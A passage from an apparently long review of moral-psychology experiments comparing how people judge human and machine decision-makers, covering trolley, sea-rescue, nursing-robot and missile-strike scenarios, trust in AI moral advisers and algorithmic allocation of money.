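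Zhang and colleagues then changed the dilemma. They asked 195 undergraduates about the ordinary trolley problem, with either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" at the switch. A second group of 194 read the *footbridge dilemma*, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody off a bridge into its path. Everyone learned what the agent had done and rated it for morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame on 100-point scales.

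In the switch dilemma, participants blamed the AI more than the railway worker (43.97 against 31.63) and rated its behaviour less moral (53.13 against 61.68). Whether the agent had diverted the trolley did not affect their ratings. In the footbridge dilemma, participants rated pushing much worse than not pushing on all four scales (37.52 against 63.77 for morality), but it did not matter who had pushed.

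Zhang and colleagues explain this with the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that deliberate reasoning and automatic emotion compete. Pushing a person to their death provokes a strong emotional reaction, which may leave little attention for who did the pushing. Pulling a switch provokes a weaker reaction, so people can consider that perhaps a machine should not be making the decision. If that is right, participants gave the AI at the switch low ratings partly because they objected to a machine deciding, even though the scale was meant for rating the decision itself. The researchers did not test this explanation and call it speculation. It is also hard to know what people imagined when they read that a computer program had pushed somebody off a bridge.

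A third experiment gave both dilemmas to 236 undergraduates. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with those of the first two, but the details cast some doubt on this. The table gives the average ratings for the trolley dilemma, combining participants who read that the agent diverted the trolley with those who read that it did not.

| Rating (0–100) | Exp. 1: human | Exp. 1: AI | Exp. 3: human | Exp. 3: AI |
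|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61.7 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 49.4 |
| Permissibility | 60.6 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Wrongness | 44.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Blame | 31.6 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 44.4 |

In the first experiment, ratings of the human and the AI differed reliably on morality and blame but not on permissibility. In the third, they differed on permissibility, and the gap in blame shrank from twelve points to less than four. The AI was rated worse in all eight comparisons, so people may well judge it slightly more harshly in general. But blame ratings alone would have shown a clear difference in the first experiment and almost none in the third.

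These results also conflict with the mine train studies. Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a human more than a mechanical robot for the sacrifice, while Zhang and colleagues found that students blamed the AI more, whatever it did. The participants, the wording and the kind of machine all differed, so there is no obvious way to choose between the two findings.

### Mentioning the engineers

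All these stories leave out where the machine came from. Chen and Xie tested what happens when participants think about its origin. They reused the mine train story and split 1,002 participants evenly among four conditions. Two conditions featured the repairman and the robot, as before. In the third, the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth used the same story as the third, but participants judged the engineers rather than the robot, answering whether it was permissible for them to program it to divert the train and whether they should.

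| Agent judged | Diverting is permissible | Agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

(For the engineers, the columns refer to programming the robot to divert the train.)

The repairman and the robot received the same permissibility score. This counts against a large difference but does not rule out a modest one, because with about 250 people per condition, the true gap could be as much as eight percentage points either way. The share of people who thought the robot should divert the train was 5.6 points higher than the share who thought the repairman should, but this difference could be due to chance.

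Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by around nine points, whether participants judged the robot or the engineers. Participants presumably already knew that people program robots, so the mention mainly drew their attention to that fact.

Some of the individual comparisons are borderline. On permissibility, the programmed robot differed reliably from both the plain robot (*p* = .029) and the repairman (*p* = .027), while the difference between the engineers and the plain robot just missed significance (*p* = .053). On what the agent should do, both conditions that mention engineers differed clearly from the plain robot but not reliably from the repairman. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison. In the two conditions that mention engineers combined, 62% of participants found the sacrifice permissible, compared with 71% in the two that do not, and chance would rarely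 produce a gap of that size in a sample this large. But this is a single experiment with one story, and a clear majority approved of the sacrifice in every condition.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. One is that people might accept a repairman's decision about a single train as a tragic exception, but dislike a standing rule that engineers set in advance, with time to reflect, for every such train. The other is that people object to giving a machine this kind of task at all, whatever its instructions.

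Chen and Xie had a language model sort participants' written reasons into themes, one of which was that a robot should not be making life-and-death decisions. This theme appeared in 7.6% of answers about the plain robot and 12.4% of answers about the programmed robot. Even if all the additional objectors had answered "impermissible", they would account for only about half of the drop in approval. The theme appeared in only 5.6% of answers about the engineers, though approval was just as low as for the programmed robot. An objection to machine deciders therefore can't be the whole explanation, and for the engineers the worry about a standing rule looks more plausible. Alternatively, the phrase "the company's engineers" may have made participants think of the company's interests and legal liability. A story about engineers at a university or a mine rescue service could test that.

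Participants' knowledge and use of AI did not predict their answers, so the effect does not seem to be a misunderstanding that familiarity with AI would correct. Chen and Xie did not specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might hold engineers less responsible when a system learns its behaviour, as most modern AI systems do.

The experiment means that people are not always judging the same thing when they judge a "machine's decision." Outside the laboratory, people who hear about a harmful decision by an AI system usually also hear which company made the system. Their judgments may therefore resemble the lower two rows of the table more than the upper two. If so, experiments with an anonymous robot would overestimate how readily people accept a machine's choices.

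### Which differences have held up

The largest body of evidence on the mine train comes from Malle and colleagues (2025). According to Chen and Xie's summary, these thirteen studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. The remaining difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for failing to act. People seem to sympathise with a human who cannot bring himself to kill, but not with a robot that fails to act.

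This pattern differs from the first experiment of 2016, in which people blamed the human and the mechanical robot about equally for doing nothing (27.8 and 31.4) but blamed the human much more for the sacrifice (47.9 and 24.0). The participants who set the robot's blame to zero may explain part of the change. They lower the robot's score for both choices, which exaggerates the gap for acting and hides the gap for doing nothing. Blame for acting, relative to blame for doing nothing, has remained higher for a human than for a robot, although this difference was not reliably present in the second experiment of 2016 and Zhang and colleagues did not find it.

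The 2015 findings on permissibility and wrongness have held up less well. Chen and Xie found no difference in permissibility between the repairman and the robot, and the wrongness result did not recur in 2016. This may be partly because most people already favour the utilitarian option in the mine train story, so whether the agent is a human or a robot can make little difference to their judgments. Kneer and Viehoff (2025), who found a value fork in the allocation of scarce resources, make the same point about standard sacrificial dilemmas.

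Some evidence suggests that people want different things from humans and machines when the sacrifice is more disturbing. Chen and Xie cite Chu and Liu (2023) on dilemmas like the footbridge, where the agent has to use the victim as a means of saving the others. Fewer participants thought that a human should do this than thought a robot should. Zhang and colleagues found no difference between human and AI in the footbridge dilemma, but their participants rated an act that had already happened. People may be more likely to think that a robot should push the victim, but disapprove of the push as much as they would if a human had done it.

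The difference in blame may also be peculiar to dilemmas. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied interactions between people and autonomous machines and found that people blamed whichever party had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the mine dilemma, people disagree about which choice violates a norm, so their ideas about the agent can affect blame more. Nearly all the evidence here concerns killing. In *Artificial Morality*, Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to low-stakes dilemmas, where the harm is substantial but nobody dies, a kind of decision that machines already make much more often.

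Even the clearest differences in these experiments are modest compared with those in whether people accept a machine as a moral decision-maker. The largest gap Zhang and colleagues found between human and AI, in blame in their first experiment, corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5, compared with 1.6 in Bigman and Gray's experiments on driving and parole. The studies used different participants, scales and stories, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but those differences probably don't explain all of a threefold gap.

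## What standards are machines held to outside sacrificial dilemmas?

The mine train story can't show whether people expect machines to save the most lives or just to act, because diverting the train does both. As Sundvall and colleagues point out, people may wonder why anyone gave a robot the job if it does nothing.

They therefore wrote a dilemma in which both options are rescues. In a future where robots do rescue work, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water and the boaters drift away from the fisherman. A human or robot lifeguard has time to reach the fisherman or the boaters, but not both. Saving the two boaters is the utilitarian choice. Saving the fisherman fits what the researchers call "folk justice", the ordinary sense that innocent people should come first or that culprits should get what they deserve. The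 lifeguard acts without orders, so participants can't shift responsibility to a superior.

Sundvall and colleagues used this story in a web survey and seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers each read about one lifeguard making one choice. On a seven-point approval scale, they rated the robot about one point higher for saving the fisherman than for saving the boaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and could be due to chance. People therefore objected to the utilitarian choice mainly when a robot made it, the opposite of what the early mine train results would suggest.

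The next two experiments, at a Helsinki library, tested whether the kind of robot mattered. Participants approved less when an android that could think for itself saved the boaters than when a human or a simple programmed drone did. The researchers then swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think for itself and the android only followed its programming. Participants now preferred both robots to save the fisherman, so either a human-like body or a human-like mind may be enough to produce the effect. The evidence is weak, however, because the *p*-value for the key result in all three experiments fell between .038 and .042, just under the usual limit of .05.

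The web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yleisradio, drew about 19,000 responses to each question. The results show how much innocence matters to people, but all the questions were about a robot, so they can't show whether people judge robots and humans differently. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave an average of 6.32 to saving the fisherman and 2.94 to saving the drunk boaters. When a motor fault caused the crash and nobody was to blame, they barely preferred saving the two boaters (5.10) to saving the one fisherman (4.93). Respondents always answered the version with the drunk boaters first, which may have influenced their later answers.

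### When both parties are equally innocent

The three largest experiments varied who was drunk. In two of them, one with 912 English speakers and one with 811 Czechs, either the fisherman or the boaters had caused the crash. In the third, with 915 English speakers, both parties were drunk or both were sober, and an unexpected wave caused the crash. The table shows how many points lower, on a seven-point acceptability scale, participants rated the android's rescue than the same rescue by a human.

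| Rescue | English speakers | Czechs |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one drunk fisherman, not two sober boaters | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Saves two drunk boaters, not one sober fisherman | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Saves one person, not two, with both parties equally innocent or guilty | 0.49 | – |
| Saves two people, not one, with both parties equally innocent or guilty | 0.05 | – |

The gaps of 0.05 and 0.06 could easily be due to chance, but the others are reliable. When both parties were equally innocent or guilty, participants preferred that either lifeguard save two people rather than one, and they judged the android more harshly than the human only when it saved one. This reverses the first experiment, where the robot lost approval for saving two people. Participants gave their lowest rating to the android's decision to save one innocent fisherman instead of two innocent boaters. The researchers had expected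 them to object most to saving one drunk fisherman instead of two drunk boaters.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge robots more harshly than humans for violating the most salient moral standard in a situation, but judge the two about equally for respecting it. Across their pooled experiments, a robot that rescued the guilty party scored 0.29 standard deviations below a human who did the same. For rescuing the innocent party, the difference was 0.06, which could be due to chance.

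The second row of the table fits this conclusion less well. Saving two drunk people and leaving a sober man to drown violates the standard that participants cared about most, yet English speakers judged the android and the human similarly. They may have thought that saving two lives partly justified the choice, and judged the android more harshly only when its choice had no such defence. But the Finnish and Czech participants judged the robot more harshly even for this choice. In another experiment, with 446 participants, the choice was between one drunk boater and a fisherman. Saving the boater had no obvious defence, but participants did not judge robots reliably more harshly than humans for it. The evidence supports the general claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans mainly for bad choices, but it doesn't establish a precise rule for which bad choices.

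The researchers can only speculate about the cause. People may make allowances for a human lifeguard, who risks drowning and has to make a distressing decision. They may also think that the point of using a robot is to get better decisions, so a robot that decides badly has failed to justify its use.

### Machines that disobey orders

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) compared people's judgements of human and robot nurses in a story set in 2035. A patient refuses some medicine, but the supervising doctor has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. Participants read that the nurse either forced the patient to take it or respected the refusal, then rated the nurse's behaviour on ten items, such as whether it was "morally right" or "inhumane".

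In the first experiment, 135 library visitors rated forced medication 0.97 points lower on a seven-point scale when the robot nurse did it than when the human nurse did. They rated the two nurses about equally for respecting the refusal.

To test whether the gap would disappear, the researchers told 981 online participants either that colleagues praised the nurse's work or that the nurse kept making mistakes. The robot still scored lower than the human for forcing the medicine, by 0.58 points when it was described as competent and 0.68 when it was not, so the result doesn't depend on people assuming that robots are bad at nursing. In another experiment, the gap was 0.56 points when the patient's condition was unchanged the next day and 0.70 when the patient had died. The gap also remained when an AI doctor gave the order instead of a human one.

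Refusing to force the medicine didn't lower participants' opinion of the robot and sometimes raised it. Participants were more lenient towards an incompetent robot that disobeyed the doctor than towards an incompetent human who did. In the experiment with the AI doctor, they gave their highest approval to a robot nurse that disobeyed it. Respecting the patient's refusal also means doing nothing, so people evidently don't want machines to act in every situation. But forcing the medicine involves using physical force, obeying an order and overriding the patient's will, and the experiments can't show which of these bothered participants more in a robot than in a human.

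Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought forced medication would be even worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others pointed out that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for an explanation.

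Disobedience also affected blame in a military story. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz told participants about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot whose superiors had ordered a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The agent could launch the missile and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. According to the summary by Sundvall and colleagues, participants blamed the human pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the human for disobeying.

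Malle, Magar and Scheutz suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, so that calling off the strike breaches a duty. People may not think an AI has the same duty. Laakasuo and colleagues report that the difference shrank when both agents were free to decide for themselves, which supports this explanation.

People can want the AI and the pilot to do the same thing and still blame them differently. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reviewed research on life-and-death decisions and concluded that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when they say how each should decide. For example, people might agree that both should launch the missile but find it easier to excuse the AI for not doing so.

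In the nurse and missile stories, people seem to tolerate a machine that protects somebody by disobeying an order, either the patient from forced treatment or the child from the missile. They may like machines that show restraint, whatever their orders. Researchers could test this by having a machine disobey an order to hold back.

### Intentions and outcomes

Researchers have also looked for a rule that covers many kinds of decision. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. They described the same action as done by either a human or a machine, and randomly assigned each participant to one version. The scenarios ranged from car accidents to plagiarism, surveillance and biased hiring.

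People judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios with physical harm, and humans more harshly in scenarios about unfairness. They condemned a human more than a machine for making a biased decision about hiring, admissions or promotion, but gave a human more credit for correcting one. They also judged humans more harshly for plagiarism and for misusing a national flag. In the surveillance scenarios, people objected more to machines monitoring school attendance, but more to humans watching an airport terminal.

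Hidalgo and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In their statistical models, ratings of machines depend mainly on how much harm people think the action caused. Ratings of humans depend on an *interaction* between harm and intention, meaning that the effect of harm varies with how intentional the action seems, so people can rate a very harmful act by a human mildly if it seems unintentional.

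People also tend to think that a human either fully intended an action or hardly intended it at all, whereas their ratings of a machine's intention vary less. As a result, they are more forgiving of machines when an action looks intentional, but more forgiving of humans when it looks like an accident.

Suppose a branch falls onto a road, and a driver swerves to avoid it and hits a cyclist. Most people would see no intention to harm and would largely excuse the driver. If a self-driving car did the same, they would pay more attention to the cyclist's injury. Now suppose a manager rejects every applicant from a particular neighbourhood. People would probably suspect prejudice and condemn the manager more than a program that rejected the same applicants.

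The principle has limits. Hidalgo and colleagues found that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people judge humans more harshly for unfairness, but not why they judge machines more harshly for physical harm. Perceived intention may also partly result from moral judgment. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a theory which predicts that when people see a moral violation, they perceive more intention in whoever committed it. If the theory is right, people may see intention in the manager partly because they already condemn the decision.

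The nurse experiment in which the patient sometimes died tests more directly whether people judge machines more by outcomes than they judge humans, because the researchers varied the outcome themselves. If people do, the death should have lowered the robot's rating more than the human's. Among participants who read that the nurse forced the medicine on the patient, the death lowered the human's rating by 0.46 points and the robot's by 0.60, but there was no reliable evidence that the outcome mattered more for the robot. With only 267 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

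Hidalgo and colleagues also use the principle to explain why people prefer machines to be utilitarian, although they found only a slight and statistically unreliable effect when they repeated the mine train experiment with 200 people.

### Fairness or the best total outcome

In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found a "value fork" in how people want scarce resources to be allocated. According to Chen and Xie's summary, people were more likely to judge that an AI should choose fairness over maximising total welfare than to judge that a human should. This is further evidence against the idea that people simply expect machines to be utilitarian.

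These aims can conflict when, for example, a health service has a limited supply of vaccine for two towns. Sending all of it to the more crowded town would prevent the most deaths, so someone who thought machines should always produce the best total outcome would want an AI to do that. Dividing it equally would give both towns the same protection. Kneer and Viehoff's result suggests that when such aims conflict, people are more likely to want equal treatment from an AI than from a human.

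The sea rescue experiments are also evidence against a general demand for utilitarian machines, but the double standard they found is different from a value fork. Participants ranked the rescues in broadly the same way for humans and robots. They preferred saving innocent people to saving guilty ones, and two people to one if all else was equal, but they judged a robot more harshly than a human for choosing badly. In a value fork, people think the right choice itself depends on who makes it. An engineer could respond to the sea rescue results by building a robot that reliably does what people want from a human lifeguard. That wouldn't be enough in a value fork, where people would want the machine to choose differently from a human.

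Kneer and Viehoff's finding is compatible with the greater condemnation of unfair humans in *How Humans Judge Machines*, because judging what should happen is different from reacting to what somebody did. People can want an AI to give more weight to fairness when it allocates resources and still be angrier at a human who discriminates, because they suspect the human of prejudice.

### Can a general dislike of machine deciders explain the results?

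Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines as moral decision-makers, which could in principle affect how people rate all of a machine's decisions. If this objection lowered every rating equally, the gap between human and machine would be the same for every decision. In the sea rescue experiment with equally innocent or guilty parties, each participant rated both rescues. Those who read about the android rated it about half a point lower than others rated the human for saving one person, but almost the same for saving two.

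Popular decisions score so close to the top of the scale that a penalty for machines may be partly hidden. In the web survey, 72.5% of respondents gave the robot the highest possible score for saving the innocent fisherman. But the same respondents gave it an average of only 2.94 for saving the drunk boaters. A uniform penalty would have been visible for that unpopular rescue, yet English speakers in the experiments rated the android and the human almost the same.

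A dislike of machine deciders can't by itself explain why people sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. People blame an AI less than a pilot for cancelling a missile strike, and they condemn a biased human more than a biased machine. Their judgments must depend on the content of the decision and on what they expect of each kind of agent.

People may still judge machines slightly more harshly in general. Across all the sea rescue experiments, Sundvall and colleagues found that people rated robots' decisions 0.17 standard deviations lower than humans', though the difference came mostly from the bad decisions. A low opinion of a decision-maker does not necessarily make people judge its decisions more harshly. Laakasuo and colleagues give the example of a child, who would be unsuited to making many moral decisions. If someone forced a child to make one and it ended in harm, people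 would probably judge the child more leniently than an adult.

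## Does a good decision make a machine an acceptable decision-maker?

If people reject machines only because they expect bad decisions, a machine already in use should gradually win them over by deciding well. But good decisions won't help much if people object to the machine whatever it decides.

### What would show a dissociation

Suppose people rate a computer that decides parole 2 out of 5 as a decision-maker, but rate one of its decisions to release a prisoner 4 out of 5. The difference proves little, because people may answer the second question more generously. Researchers learn more by varying one part of the story and seeing which rating changes.

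Researchers can keep the decision to release a reformed prisoner the same and replace the computer with the committee. If only the eligibility rating changes, who decides affects that rating but not the judgment of the release. Researchers can also keep the computer and have it release a dangerous prisoner instead. If only the rating of the release changes, the content of the decision doesn't affect how people judge the computer's eligibility.

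Either result is weak without the other. A rating that never changes may seem independent of everything only because the question is too vague to measure anything. When both patterns appear in one experiment, each rating has changed with something, so an insensitive scale can't explain the results.

A good decision might make the computer somewhat more acceptable as a decision-maker but still much less acceptable than the committee. That would be a partial dissociation, in which people's judgment of the decision affects whom they accept as the decision-maker but doesn't fully determine it.

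Separate samples can also mislead. If half of one sample rejects the computer and half of another approves of its releases, possibly no one does both, because the people who approve could be the same people who accept the computer.

### Surgery and missile strikes with known outcomes

After their driving and parole experiments, Bigman and Gray ran four more experiments and a replication in which they told participants what the agent decided and how the decision turned out.

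In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation can repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. There is little time, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, an autonomous computer system, decides to operate. Jason dies in one experiment and regains control of his body in another.

In the military story, a drone over Baghdad detects a man hiding in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or a computer called CompNet decides to fire a missile. The missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school.

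Participants then rated the agent on the three-statement permissibility scale, from 1 to 5. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 210 to 240 usable participants.

| Story and outcome | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Missile kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Missile kills four children, no mention of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |

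In the first and third experiments, participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the machine was "totally lacking" in it, which could have turned them against the machine. Bigman and Gray left these descriptions out of the fourth experiment, and the gap hardly changed (last row). They also left them out of the story in which the child recovers.

The computer that chose the operation scored below the neutral midpoint of 3 even when Jason recovered, which is about as good an outcome as the story allows. Its score was close to that of the doctor whose patient died (2.71 against 2.81), though the two figures come from different samples and slightly different texts, so they can't be compared precisely. The computer still clearly scored lower than a doctor whose patient recovered.

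People rated both the doctor and the computer higher in the experiment where Jason recovers than in the one where he dies, the doctor by 0.62 points and the computer by 0.80. The gap between them was therefore slightly smaller, but chance could easily produce a change of that size.

Bigman and Gray tested this more rigorously by varying both the decider and the outcome of the missile story in a single experiment. They recruited 485 people and kept 459. In the new version, which has a good outcome, the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to a few civilians.

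Averaged over the two outcomes, the computer, CompNet, scored 1.90 and Colonel Jones scored 3.53. Averaged over the two deciders, ratings were 3.08 when the missile killed a terrorist and 2.37 when it killed four schoolchildren. The difference between deciders was therefore 1.63 points, more than twice the 0.71-point difference between outcomes. Partial eta squared, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.39 for the decider and 0.11 for the outcome.

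If participants had objected to the computer only because of bad results, they should have rated it as highly as the colonel when the result was good. The gap between the two deciders would then have depended on the outcome, which is called an *interaction*. The interaction was not significant (*p* = .112), but this doesn't prove that the gap was the same size after good and bad outcomes. Experiments need far more participants to detect a modest interaction than to detect a difference of the same size between two groups. CompNet's ratings after a bad outcome were also close to the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall further.

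### A good outcome is not the same as a good decision

In both versions of the surgery story, the decision-maker knows the same facts and takes the same 5% risk with a child's life, and the endings differ only by luck. Someone who thinks a computer should not have taken that risk can still object after Jason recovers, just as one can criticise a drunk driver who got home safely. Changing the outcome is therefore an imperfect way to change the quality of the decision.

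Another limit of these experiments is that they mainly measure eligibility. Bigman and Gray report no separate rating of whether operating or firing was right. They did collect some other judgments, such as how much compensation the victim's family deserved, but they moved these to the supplementary materials and describe the effects as less clear than they had hoped. The experiments show that a good outcome does not remove the objection to the machine. They don't show that the participants who objected still approved of its decision, though most may have approved of an operation that saved a child from paralysis.

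A comparison with the sea rescue experiments gives some indirect support for that assumption. Sundvall and colleagues found that participants rated a robot's decision to rescue the innocent party only 0.06 standard deviations below the same decision by a human. When Jason recovered, HealthComp scored 0.62 standard deviations below Dr. Jones as a decision-maker. So after a good result, participants rated the machine's decision almost as highly as a human's, but still rated the machine lower as a decision-maker. The stories, participants and machines all differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

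### A better success rate

A single operation is also weak evidence of how reliable a decider is. In their last pair of experiments, Bigman and Gray gave participants a track record instead of an outcome.

In the first, 201 people chose whether Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp should decide about Jason's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. This is close to the 74% who chose the more accurate decision-maker in Bambauer and Risch's survey, where the decisions were mostly about money. More than a quarter of participants still preferred the doctor, whose failure rate was five times the computer's.

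The second experiment had 482 participants, 73 of whom Bigman and Gray excluded for failing comprehension questions. Each person rated a single decider, who had a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Everyone also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, so they had something to compare the figure with. HealthComp again scored lower than Dr. Jones (2.49 against 2.94), and the success rate made no reliable difference to either. The expert computer scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference that just missed significance (*p* = .067). (Bigman and Gray print a partial eta squared of 0.34 for the overall difference between doctor and computer, but their test statistic implies about 0.03, which is a small effect.)

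Participants ignored the machine's expertise when they did not see it next to a human's, but they ignored the doctor's expertise too, so the effect was not specific to machines. Bigman and Gray suggest that a figure like 95% may mean little on its own, even with an average to compare it to, and that side-by-side presentation makes the advantage hard to miss. Or people may not think that the right to decide depends on being a little better than average, for doctors or for computers.

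The two experiments may also have measured different things. People who have to choose who decides about Jason have a strong reason to pick whoever is more likely to save him, even if they find both options unsatisfactory. People rating how appropriate it is for a computer to decide don't face that pressure. The 72% therefore shows that many people will accept a machine over a worse human, but not that they think a machine should have the job. It does rule out the strongest kind of dissociation, in which the expected quality of a machine's decisions doesn't affect whether people want it to decide.

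The 0.45-point gap between doctor and computer is also about half as large as when Jason died. Telling participants how often each decider succeeds may have removed the part of the objection that rested on low expectations, though Bigman and Gray did not compare the experiments in this way.

### Agreeing with the adviser and still not trusting it

If people approve of a machine's decision but are still reluctant to accept the machine as a decision-maker, they may expect it to decide badly next time. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, measured this expectation directly in four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. The studies concerned advisers who recommend what somebody else should do in a moral dilemma.

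Each of the two main studies had a little over a thousand participants, who read a dilemma and first said what they thought the character should do. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill a group of people hiding in a cellar unless somebody smothers a crying baby. In another, redirecting poisonous gas would save several hospital patients but kill one person in a different room. Participants then read a recommendation from an adviser described as either a human expert or an AI, with the same wording in both cases. Afterwards, they rated how trustworthy the adviser was, from 1 to 7, and how far they expected its advice to match their own view on a different moral problem.

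Because participants had committed to a position beforehand, Myers and Everett could tell how far each person agreed with the advice. Their data are unusually useful here because they include the same people's judgments of both the recommendation and the adviser.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it for other issues and would blame somebody more for following its advice. The gap in trust remained in every type of dilemma after Myers and Everett adjusted for how much participants agreed with the advice. People who agreed equally with a recommendation would therefore tend to trust its source less if they believed it was an AI.

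However, agreement itself had a large effect, which suggests that people judge an adviser partly by its advice. In all four of these adjusted analyses, agreement explained more of the variation in trust than whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

Expectations about future advice help to explain the remainder. Participants who agreed with a human's advice took this as a sign that they would agree with the human again. Those who agreed with the AI's advice did not draw the same conclusion about the AI, and they expected more disagreement in future than those who agreed with a human. Myers and Everett suggest that people regard good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. The evidence for this was modest in the first study (*p* = .031) and much stronger in the second (*p* < .001). Participants who agreed with the advice and expected to agree in future trusted the adviser more, though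 this correlation can't establish that the expectation produced the trust.

This makes Bigman and Gray's experiments harder to interpret. Somebody who reads that HealthComp saved Jason might think that it got lucky, or that it would do something terrible with the next patient. Such a person would reject the machine despite its good decision because of the decisions they expect it to make later. An experiment with a single story can't distinguish this person from someone who would reject even a machine that was always right.

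What people expect to disagree about is less certain. In their second main study, Myers and Everett found that participants were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice, which implies they expected it to favour the greater good. In the last of the four studies, 377 participants read about a masked man who will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague. They saw how four unlabelled advisers responded to three versions of the story. One adviser always recommended the killing and one always opposed it. A third changed its recommendation when the number of lives at stake rose from five to about a thousand. The fourth changed its recommendation only when the employee was a woman called Julie instead of a man called James.

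Participants then learned that at least one of the advisers was an AI and guessed which was which. Almost half (48.5%) thought the adviser who always recommended killing was the most likely to be the AI. The most common choice for the human was the adviser who always opposed killing (38.2%), who was also the most trusted. The least trusted was the one whose advice depended on James or Julie.

This evidence suggests that people expect a machine to be ruthless more than they expect it to be erratic. But the result depends on which advisers participants are shown. An earlier, smaller version of the study had no adviser who always recommended the sacrifice, and participants thought the erratic adviser was the most likely to be the AI.

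Myers and Everett's results don't quite measure eligibility either, because trusting an adviser is different from thinking that it should decide. People trusted the AI less than a human, but its average trust rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not reject it. They might well have reacted more strongly to an AI that smothered the baby itself.

### Choosing the algorithm and liking its decisions less

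In all the experiments discussed so far, people are reluctant to accept a machine as a decision-maker even when its decision is good. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found the opposite in an experiment on sharing money, where people were willing to let a machine decide but rated its decisions less favorably than a human's.

Their online experiment had 212 participants, nearly all of them students from the University of Hamburg's pool of volunteers. Most of them first earned tokens in three tasks, which represent three common explanations of why some people earn more than others:

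- luck, where a coin toss could win them 100 tokens;
- effort, where they had 15 seconds to count the zeros in two grids of zeros and ones, for 100 tokens each;
- talent, where they could win 100 tokens by solving a puzzle from a standard intelligence test.

The tokens were worth real money, but participants didn't yet know how much each kind was worth. The software then paired participants and showed both people what each had earned. A decision-maker would look at the pair's tokens and could move some from one person to the other.

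Before any such decision, each participant chose whether another participant or an algorithm should make it. The human decision-maker received a flat payment whatever the result and was told only to decide fairly. For the algorithm, Chugunova and Luhan had surveyed 506 people in Britain and Germany about what would be fair in each situation. The algorithm chose each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who gave it. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did so with the same probability. Participants knew that the algorithm drew on such a survey but not exactly how. If the two members of a pair disagreed about who should decide, the decision-maker was chosen at random.

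Everyone did this six times with different partners. They saw the six decisions only after the last round, when they also learned who or what had made each one. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how happy they were with each decision and how fair it was.

More than 60% of the choices were for the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want it mainly as a protection against bias, so they created a possible source of bias. All participants, including the human decision-makers, had picked their favourite of two paintings at the start, and in one version of the experiment everybody could see who had picked which. A shared taste in paintings can be enough to make people favour one another. But the algorithm's share was almost the same with this information (63.9%) and without it (63.3%), so fear of a biased human doesn't seem to explain why people chose it.

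Although most participants wanted the algorithm to decide, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness. The comparison uses each person's own ratings of human and algorithmic decisions, and adjusts for how the tokens were divided and whether the person lost any.

A single attitude towards machines does not easily explain both results, because the two judgments moved in opposite directions. Somebody who dislikes machines, for example, should both avoid the algorithm and rate its decisions lower.

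In this experiment, people who got the decider they had asked for showed no sign of being more satisfied with the result than people who got the other one. The estimated effect on satisfaction was −0.02 points, and its margin of error excludes a benefit of more than about 0.2 points. If approval of a decider carried over to its decisions, people who got their preferred decider should have been more satisfied.

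### How much weight the reversal can bear

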